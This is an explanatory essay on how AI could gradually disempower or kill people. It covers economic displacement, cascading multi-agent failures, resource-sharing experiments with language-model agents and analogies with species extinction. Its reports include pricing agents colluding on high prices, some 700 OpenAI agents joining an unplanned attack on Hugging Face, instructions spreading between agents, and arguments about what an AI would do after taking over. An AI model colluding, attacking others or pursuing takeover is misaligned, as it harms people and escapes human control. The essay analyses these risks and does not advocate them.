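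Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. Early choices can also set countries on different paths for a long time, as when an Act of 1846 settled the width of Britain's railway tracks. If one large region kept people in charge, its population might survive a disaster elsewhere. It would be less safe from planetary heating, which would affect every region.

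People who grow up with robots might become attached to them and defend them politically. Jedlička describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Other people might feel that the machines were controlling them and rebel, since people who think they are losing a freedom often try to get it back.

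He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation that very advanced AI is coming. This change could happen before the technology arrives, and might slow or stop its development. He doesn't estimate when this might happen or how likely it is, and presents his mechanisms as a way to imagine more possible futures.

His charge that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict is only partly fair. As he acknowledges, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would stop a revolution, which is a reason to expect resistance to fail, though they don't examine it in much detail.

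John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on LessWrong, makes a similar point about the final stage. He thinks it unlikely that people would die passively from explosive industrial growth. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI systems in time or become enough of a threat that the systems exterminated them. People would die passively only if the AI systems took away all their power almost at once, and cared just enough to avoid killing them directly but not enough to avoid killing billions as a side effect. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

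If he is right, accidental extinction is less likely, but people aren't necessarily safer, since the accident may turn into a war. The boiling oceans in his example are also an unusually clear warning. People have known for decades that burning fossil fuels heats the planet, yet emissions from them were still at a record high in 2025. Hunger makes people desperate, but it also leaves them too weak to fight, and in Bengal many of the starving died near shops that had food.

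### Resistance in 2026

Public reactions so far look more like the political resistance Jedlička describes than quiet acceptance. In 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. People have also campaigned against data centres, and Jedlička lists hunger strikes outside AI companies and attempts to sabotage models by planting bad training data.

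Supporters of AI have mobilised too, for example through the industry's political fund. But AI companies don't all support the same side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Some of the companies' money therefore pays for the kind of correcting feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios.

This opposition has not stopped the industry's rapid growth, and its victories have been mostly local or limited. Jedlička accepts that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, though he thinks they could grow quickly if people's grievances are not addressed. It is also unclear how relevant today's protests are to the risk of extinction. Someone who campaigns against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills may drop their objection if the company builds it in a desert instead.

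### Resistance that comes too late

Today's opponents succeed mainly where companies and politicians still need them. About 11,500 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and, after nearly five months, won rules on how studios may use AI. The studios gave in because they couldn't make films and television without writers. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked as much, the studios could have waited for the writers to run out of money.

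A rough calculation shows how this bargaining power might fade. Suppose machines could produce a share *m* of a country's output with no human help (in 2026, *m* is still close to zero). A strike by every worker would then cut output by 1 − *m*. If *m* were 10 per cent, the strike would stop nine-tenths of the economy, and employers would have to negotiate within days. At 90 per cent, it would do about as much damage as a deep recession. At 99 per cent, the owners of the machines could ignore it for years.

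The decline need not be this smooth, because the whole economy depends on some jobs. A few thousand engineers who keep the power grid running could shut down an economy in which machines did 99 per cent of the work. Owners would know this, and would have good reason to automate those jobs early or pay the engineers very well.

People may not use their power while they have it, because the early stages of a machine economy could be pleasant, as in Critch's production web. Jedlička concedes that some dangers become visible only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios might unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, people might depend on automated farms and deliveries for food, and if a revolt shut the machines down,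 the rebels would be the first to starve.

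## Failures that spread through systems run by many agents

Automated farms and deliveries could also stop because something broke, without a revolt. People would then die because they had no other way to get food, clean water or electricity. Unlike starvation through high food prices or a poisoned environment, which requires machines that keep working, this could happen well before machines can manage without people. People would only need to have handed agents the power grid, banks, ports and warehouses, and to have forgotten how to run them.

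### How a small fault grows

Engineers call a system tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly reaches the next, with little slack in between. City supermarkets hold a few days' food. To restock them, lorries need fuel, filling stations need electricity to pump it, and everyone needs a working payment system. Suppose that each failure in such a network causes R further failures on average. If R is less than 1, the average number of failures that follow from one fault, including the fault itself, is

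1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If each failure causes R more on average, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once R reaches 1, the failures can continue until there is little left to break. A company that saves money by keeping less stock or fewer spare machines raises R slightly for everyone, and competition encourages all companies to do it.

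Backups help only if they don't fail together. Suppose ten companies supply a city's food, and each has a 1 per cent chance of shutting down in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten shut down is one in 10²⁰. If a tenth of each company's risk comes from a flaw in an AI model that all ten use, that chance rises to about one in a thousand.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because few companies can afford to build the best ones. Those agents would have the same weaknesses. Ordinary software already has this problem. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair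 many of the computers by hand.

Agents can also pass errors on to each other. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested it on factual questions using each version. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, so each rewrite lost, on average, roughly 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers. Today's models would probably lose fewer, and a firm that checked its figures against the original would catch most of the losses.

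Harmful instructions can spread between agents faster than people can respond. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation with up to a million agents in which a single doctored image could corrupt the whole population, because each affected agent passed the problem on. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, it would grow from one to a million in 20 steps. At one step a minute, all million agents would be affected by the time an engineer had spent 20 minutes understanding the problem.

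The engineer might also be out of practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that height, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of lost skill among doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the clinics adopted it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the drop.

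### A weakened society and a trigger

How far a fault spreads also depends on the condition of the society it hits. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that slowly weaken the economy, politics and public trust, until society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

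Her example of the accumulative route, "the perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Forged videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

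This scenario begins with a deliberate cyberattack, but an accident could also cause a huge blackout. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, and trouble on a few power lines grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not how it could kill everyone. The pandemic killed well under 1 per cent of the world's population.

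Jedlička complains that her scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. That complaint applies especially well to power grids, because engineers have built them with feedback that limits failures. When supply suddenly falls short, automatic switches cut off some customers within seconds to keep the power on for the rest.

### Experiments with shared resources

Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents into three types. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate instead (collusion). Seven factors can lead to these failures: unequal information, the pattern of connections between agents, selection, unstable feedback, a lack of trustworthy commitments, abilities or goals that appear only in a group, and weak security.

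Researchers have studied conflict by giving agents a resource to share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model shared a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches in private and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The group could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes per agent. If each agent took 12 tonnes, the lake would be empty in the third month. Other versions used a pasture and a river. Most of the 15 models never kept the resource going for the full 12 months, and the best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs.

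Small changes had a large effect on how well the agents preserved the shared resource. When they could not talk to each other, they overused it by 22 per cent. Groups lasted four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence telling agents how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. Adding a selfish newcomer reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 53 to 33 per cent.

Newer models still deplete shared resources when demand is high. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model act as electricity users with a shared energy reserve. The agents couldn't communicate, and each had instructions to keep its own electricity running. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when their demand didn't exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that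 rate, they drew the reserve down so far that it refilled more slowly, which left less for later.

They could have avoided this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish but patient users, who valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's, would have kept the reserve going.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery, wrote laws for it as short computer programs and voted on them. Together they needed 35 units of fish a round. The table shows how often groups got through 12 rounds without any agent starving, across eight models. Expelled agents didn't count as starving.

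| Fish available | Sustainable catch per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Barely enough | falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too little | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement with plenty of fish, from 21 to 30 successful runs out of 40, could be due to chance once Rehm allows for the number of comparisons. With too few fish, the success rate rose to 27.5 per cent when the agents either reasoned at greater length or started with a reserve of 100 units. All the successful groups that reasoned longer had removed members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five members.

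The agents often proposed laws to expel someone but rarely passed them. In a separate test, Rehm had agents vote many times on the same expulsion law. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would come later.

Larger groups of agents may do worse than smaller ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for selfish or public-spirited users, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. When users shared a resource, groups of four got 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible total income to the best, while groups of 64 got 15 per cent of the way. Some small groups happened to contain only cooperators, who earned so much that others copied them. The agents had only two choices and couldn't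 communicate, so real groups might do better. But Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which programs collecting training data for AI accidentally overwhelmed small code-hosting websites.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026. More capable agents might cooperate better, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably improve cooperation. A more serious limitation is that the agents needed the resource themselves, so they had a reason to conserve it. Agents running an economy would have no such reason to conserve farmland or drinking water that only people used.

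### Markets and unplanned group behaviour

In experiments reviewed by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, language models that set prices for competing firms in simulated markets sometimes coordinated on high prices or divided the market between them without being told to. In one experiment, by Fish and colleagues, pricing agents running on GPT-4 settled on prices well above the competitive level. If food sellers' agents did the same, the poorest customers could go hungry. But colluding sellers still want customers who can pay, so they would have no reason to price everyone out.

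Unplanned collective behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unplanned attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by METR.

### Why past cascades stopped

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues report that later research found the high-speed programs had made the crash worse but had not caused it. An automatic rule halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned, most prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

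Blackouts can take hours to repair. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds. Protective equipment disconnected the power lines to France, which kept the failure from spreading across Europe. Engineers restarted hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power, and France and Morocco sent electricity. Nearly everyone had power again by the next morning.

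Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's power grid in 2017, and some homes had no electricity for most of a year. Researchers estimated about 3,000 extra deaths over roughly the first five months, or about one for every 1,100 residents, even though repair crews, food and fuel were arriving from the mainland.

A machine economy could keep some of these protections and even improve them, since software can stop a process faster than a person can. Hammond and colleagues suggest requiring pauses when a system behaves strangely, returning to earlier strategies, updating gradually and using a greater variety of models. Firms that compete on speed would probably resist the pauses. Pausing also works better for a stock exchange than for a water supply, because people can't go long without water.

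Spain recovered quickly from its blackout partly because France and Morocco still had power. Outside help would be less certain if the same AI model ran grids on widely separated continents. One bad update could shut them all down on the same day, even though no power lines connect them. Repairs would also take longer if few engineers had ever started a power station without AI. Governments could preserve those skills with regular drills, just as airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators.

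Even a failure of every power grid at once would be unlikely to kill everyone. The world's grain stocks, roughly 900 million tonnes, could feed 8.2 billion people for about five months at 250 kilograms a person a year, if someone could get the grain to them. After that, farmers without factory-made fertiliser could feed perhaps half of today's population, and fewer without diesel for their tractors. Billions of people might die. But about a quarter of the world's workers are still in farming, many of them with few machines, and about a billion people lived without electric power in 1800. Without power, the machines would also stop competing with the survivors for land.

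The survivors would be in more danger if the machines recovered first. After a blackout today, grid companies give priority to hospitals and water pumps. Agents that reconnected the highest-paying customers first might restore power to data centres and automated factories while cities ran out of food. The economy would then have restarted without the survivors and could resume taking over farmland.

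## What humans did to other species, and how far the comparison holds

Writers on AI usually base the comparison with other species on capability. People have wiped out many species, mostly without meaning to, by taking the land those species lived on. They could do this because they were far more capable than any other animal. AI systems may become far more capable than people, so the argument is that a machine economy could wipe people out in the same way, by taking over the farmland they need.

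### Who has used the comparison

In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec made an economic version of this comparison, which Bill Joy quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," Moravec wrote. His example was South America, where northern mammals eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

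The South American story is less clear-cut than he described. Palaeontologists have found that the continent's large marsupial-like predators were already in decline before most of their northern rivals arrived. Ground sloths lived alongside the northern animals for more than two million years and died out only after people came. Opossums, which are marsupials, spread north and now live in Canada.

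Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity eventually. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the passage as a warning and argued that people should give up some research. He worried most about technologies that can copy themselves, because one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses gorillas to raise the narrower question of whether people could stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the "gorilla problem". Campanella (2024) recounts in *AI Risk Management* that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise, by chance, to the line that led to humans, who developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Shah writes in *Can We Really Control AI?* that gorillas now depend on human will for their existence. Since gorillas are endangered but not extinct,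 they are a better example of disempowerment than of extinction. Russell wants engineers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

In a 2023 essay, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that people wiped out the western black rhinoceros because they had other uses for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it. More recently, Dave Rollo argues in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that the pursuit of economic growth, with its demand for materials and energy, has driven many species close to extinction, and that a superintelligent AI's demand for the same things could push people to the margins. Rollo works for a group that campaigns against endless growth, and he sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which has called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence.

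### What killed the animals

Hunting probably explains many of the earliest losses. About half of large mammal species died out as people spread around the world over the past 50,000 years or so, though the climate was also changing and researchers still argue about how much that contributed. The link to people is clearer in New Zealand, where nine species of moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival.

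The hunters meant to kill each moa, though nobody set out to wipe out the moas. The moas and Tegmark's rhinoceros are therefore poor examples of unintentional extinction under the rule of transferred intent that Critch and Tsimerman apply to omnicide.

Animals that people brought with them fit the idea better. Kristen Saban and John Wiens, of the University of Arizona, studied 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. Most had lived only on islands, and introduced animals such as rats, pigs and goats seem to have killed off many of them (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Sailors rarely meant to bring the rats ashore. A snake from California is now reducing the numbers of giant lizards in the Canary Islands, according to CREAF (2026), a Spanish research centre.

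A 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that introduced species played a part in around 60 per cent of documented extinctions (cited in *Invasive species & extinction*). They were usually one cause among several, and *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) notes that biologists still disagree about how important a cause they are worldwide. The closest equivalent in a machine economy would be a self-copying machine that escaped its owners, not a firm that outbids farmers for a field.

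Habitat loss, the cause that the comparison with AI usually relies on, has driven some species extinct. The Xerces blue, a butterfly of San Francisco's sand dunes, disappeared in the 1940s after builders covered the dunes with houses. Saban and Wiens found that habitat loss has been the most important cause of extinction on continents. It is also the main danger to species now under threat, most of which live on continents. In 2019 IPBES ranked changes in land and sea use first among the causes of recent damage to nature, ahead of hunting and fishing, climate change, pollution and introduced species.

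Humans have endangered a great many species by taking their habitat, but introduced animals account for more of the documented extinctions so far. Some of the difference may be due to delay, because a few birds can survive for decades in a patch of forest too small to support them in the long run.

Pollution has caused few documented extinctions on its own, but it can come close. In the 1990s, Indian farmers began treating cattle with diclofenac, a painkiller that destroys the kidneys of vultures that feed on the carcasses. The population of India's most common vulture species fell by more than 99 per cent in about 15 years. Saban and Wiens found no evidence that extinctions from climate change had increased over the past 200 years, although Wiens warns that this is a poor guide to the future. Climate change probably did wipe out the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lived only on a low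 Australian island that the sea repeatedly flooded.

### Are extinctions speeding up?

Saban and Wiens found that extinctions of plants, arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about 100 years ago and have declined since. Their finding conflicts with the view of many biologists that a mass extinction has begun and is accelerating.

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) lost since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has assessed. About three-quarters had lived only on islands, and more than half were birds or mammals. Wiens and Saban were responding to Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who had argued that losses of genera were rapidly accelerating and endangered civilisation.

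Wiens credits conservation work for some of the slowdown. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) cites research by Langhammer and colleagues, who found that conservation had improved matters, or at least slowed the decline, in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. A less encouraging explanation is that many of the most vulnerable island species had already gone extinct. Matthews (2026), in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity*, notes that people caused many island extinctions before 1500, when the IUCN's count begins.

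The records are also incomplete, as the IUCN has assessed only about 7.5 per cent of known plants and animals, according to Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025). Biologists measure extinction rates per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means one species in a million dies out each year. If 912 of the roughly 163,000 assessed species died out over 500 years, the rate was about 11. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a much higher estimate, 150 to 260, which would mean 7.5 to 13 per cent of all species have disappeared since 1500. That estimate is extrapolated from land snails, which have suffered heavy losses, to species nobody has assessed. Even the lower rate is at least ten times the natural rate, which the same paper gives as 0.1 to 1.

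### Lost, reduced and multiplied

Far more species have declined than have gone extinct. The Living Planet Index, which tracks thousands of animal populations, shows an average decline of 69 per cent between 1970 and 2018. This is an average across populations, so it doesn't mean that 69 per cent of wild animals have gone. If one population falls from 100 animals to 5 and another stays at 1,000, the index's method gives an average decline of 78 per cent, although the total number of animals has fallen by only 9 per cent.

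Some species have gained. People and their livestock now make up 95 per cent of the mass of all mammals, according to Rollo. They make up only about 4 per cent of the mass of all animals, because insects, other small creatures and fish together weigh far more.

This variety complicates any forecast about people. Biologists would count humans as a surviving species even if a catastrophe left only a few thousand people. If the human population fell by 69 per cent, there would be over five billion fewer people.

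### Turning the record into a probability

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk the comparison implies. Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one they want to predict, and see how often the outcome occurred. Freitas-Groff asked what share of species died out when a far more capable species arrived, and used that share as a first guess at the chance that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. He describes the exercise as rough and non-academic.

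The answer depends almost entirely on which cases go into it. The table shows some of his.

| Cases | Share of species or genera lost |
|---|---|
| Genera of large animals, after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals, after humans arrived | 50% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after humans arrived | 34% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over eight great apes | 6.25% |
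| Island birds, for each predatory mammal that people introduced | 0.58% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over 450 primates | 0.11% |
| Island birds, for each plant-eating mammal that people introduced | 0% |

For the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, his summary gives a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 per cent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524 per cent. A later section gives slightly higher figures. The arithmetic mean is an ordinary average, so a few large numbers dominate it. The geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, which gives small numbers much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50 per cent and 0.11 per cent is about 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 3 per cent. Neither is the correct way to combine cases this different.

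The rows for apes and primates include species other than humans. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven another species extinct. He therefore divides the human record by eight to estimate the effect of a typical clever ape. Whether that makes sense depends on what advanced AI would be like. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans had more than greater intelligence. They also had language, tools and knowledge that built up over generations. An economy of AI agents would have all of these from the start, so the undivided human figures seem more relevant to it.

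A bigger difficulty is that the method treats humanity as a species picked at random. Large animals were far more likely to die out than small ones, and people are large animals that breed slowly. But people live on every continent and eat almost anything, while most of the species lost since 1500 lived on a few islands. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, compared with about 5,700 alive today. That means about 6 per cent of mammal species died out, and people did not cause all of those losses.

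Animals also seem to have fared worse where people arrived suddenly. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues estimated in 2004 that Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost about 18 per cent of its large mammal genera, while South America lost 83 per cent and Australia 88 per cent. Climate and other differences between the continents may explain some of the gap. If familiarity with humans did protect African animals, people might also fare better with AI systems that become powerful slowly enough for people to adapt.

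The comparison is most alarming if it includes only other kinds of human. Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small humans of the Indonesian island of Flores all disappeared around the time modern humans spread into their territory. The reasons are uncertain, and Neanderthals and Denisovans left some of their DNA in people alive today.

Freitas-Groff also looked at other reference classes, including asteroids, earlier inventions and faulty products. Depending on how he combined them, the starting estimate for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range covers deliberate killing as well as accidents, so the share due to unintended harm from an economy would be smaller. His estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. Like the animal record, these estimates suggest that people are more likely to lose resources than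 to die out.

### Why some animals did well

The fate of animals that live among people depended on quite different things.

| Animal | What happened | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Working horses | The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and 3 million in 1960 | Cars and tractors did the work more cheaply |
| Cattle | About 1.5 billion are alive, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627 | People want meat and milk |
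| Dogs | They outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one | People like them and control their breeding |
| Rats and city pigeons | They thrive although people poison and trap them | They live on human leftovers and breed fast |
| Mountain gorillas | In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, they increased from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016 | Laws, armed guards and money from tourists |

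Horses are the usual comparison for workers replaced by machines. Horse numbers fell because owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter. Feeding them had taken about a quarter of American cropland, so their decline freed a great deal of land. People kept the remaining horses mainly because they enjoyed riding them, and the population has since recovered to more than six million. If humanity shrank in the same proportion as American horses did by 1960, about a billion people would be left.

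Horses owned nothing they could live on after they lost their work, whereas people with investments could go on buying food after their wages collapsed. Unlike horses, people also decide for themselves whether to have children, unless someone takes that choice away.

Being useful keeps cattle alive, but this protection is precarious. If factories could make beef and milk more cheaply without cows, farmers would keep far fewer. People would be in the same position if they survived in a machine economy because they provided some service that a later machine could perform better.

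Dogs depend on their owners' affection, and their owners decide where they live and whether they breed. Joy quotes a passage describing a similar future for people, in which a benevolent elite keeps everyone else alive and cared for but takes away their freedom, reducing them to "the status of domestic animals". Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs, wrote the passage, and Joy was troubled to find some merit in its reasoning.

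The success of rats and pigeons in cities gives less reason to expect that people could live alongside a growing population of machines. These animals can eat what people eat, so they have more food as the human population grows. Machines' waste is mostly heat, scrap and chemicals, none of which people can eat. Rats can also have several litters a year, which is why poisoning rarely gets rid of them for long. Humans would recover from losses much more slowly, because each generation takes about twenty years to grow up and have children.

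Mountain gorillas survived because governments and conservation groups decided to protect them, and because tourists will pay a lot to see them. Eastern lowland gorillas, in the nearby Democratic Republic of Congo, have lost more than half their numbers since the mid-1990s. War weakened the protection of their forests, and miners digging for metals used in electronics hunted them for food. Both kinds of gorilla were equally at people's mercy, and their fates depended on whether anyone with power protected them and kept doing so.

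### How similar people's position would be

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the logic of arguments like this one: B led to C, and A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, so A will also lead to C. Here B is human expansion, C is the extinction of other species, and A is the expansion of a machine economy. The hard part is deciding which similarities are relevant.

Writers can easily choose the animal that suits their conclusion. To warn people about AI, they can compare it to a chimpanzee that grows up in a family home and later attacks its owner, or to reassure them, to a golden retriever. We can learn little about how an AI system behaves from either animal. Collecting many cases, as Freitas-Groff did, makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones, but he still had to decide what counted as a case.

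Past extinctions show that a powerful group can destroy a weaker one without hating it. Builders covered the butterflies' dunes because they wanted houses. But these extinctions can't show that a machine economy would need the world's farmland, or that people would be unable to afford food. Moravec's prediction rests on competition for resources in a market. The marsupials didn't compete in a market, so their extinction neither strengthens nor weakens his economic argument.

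People also have advantages that no other species had. They build the AI systems and train them on human writing, so the systems share people's languages and many of their ideas, though it is much disputed whether that would make them care what happens to people. Freitas-Groff accepts that people's role in designing AI might make his species-based estimates too high. On balance he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because an AI that could improve itself might become far more capable than humans.

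Designing each system well would not necessarily control what the systems do together, as the production web illustrates. But unlike rhinoceroses threatened by poaching, people could still change the rules the whole economy runs on while they have power over it.

People can also bargain. In "We Don't Trade With Ants", Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the common remark that a superior AI would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She estimates that for $5 a day it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a human cleaner. The obstacle to hiring ants is that people can't tell them what to do or promise to pay them. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so they would not face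 this obstacle.

Trade can work with very little shared language. Monkeys at a temple in Bali steal tourists' phones and glasses and trade them back for food. Grace points out that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it. She concedes that people might eventually become less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us.

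Moving out of the way helps only if there is somewhere else to live. A family that left its farm to make room for solar panels would still need food from another farm. People have also lost their land to more powerful newcomers, even when they could talk and trade with them. In the early nineteenth century, British settlers in Tasmania turned Aboriginal hunting grounds into sheep pasture. Violence and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred in about thirty years, though descendants of the survivors live there today.

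The comparison may be too reassuring in one respect, because people need much of the nature they destroy and so often have a selfish reason to stop. After India's vultures died, carcasses rotted in the open and stray dogs, some with rabies, multiplied. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated that the loss of the vultures led to about half a million extra human deaths over five years. India banned the use of diclofenac in cattle in 2006, although some farmers kept using it illegally. Machines don't need crops, bees or living soil. If a machine economy ruined farmland, its owners would have a similar reason to stop only while they, or customers they depended on, still needed food.

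## Whether AI systems would care enough to spare people

AI systems that don't need food might still leave farms alone because they care about the people who depend on them. Several AI researchers think the systems would need to care only a little, since a civilisation spreading through space could keep people alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. Most of these researchers are considering an AI takeover, after which one or more AI systems decide what happens to everyone. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, nobody can make that decision, so the argument may not apply there.

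### The argument from low cost

Christiano set out the argument in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach by killing everyone. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down. The fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month.

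Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came to much the same view in 2025. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and the loss at well under a billionth.

The fractions are this small because space is so large. The universe is expanding, so a probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, which gives

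share lost ≈ 3 × delay in years ÷ 16.5 billion

A year's delay therefore costs about one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay one part in 66 billion.

Delay would matter more to an impatient AI. If it valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 per cent of that value, nearly 300 million times what a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt lists impatience among the exceptions to his argument, though he adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and would be more willing to make deals with people.

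Greenblatt also ranks ways of keeping people alive by the share of resources each would take. Preserving Earth as it is would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. He counts people who agree to this as survivors, so his estimates of deaths are too low for anyone who wouldn't count a copy as the same person.

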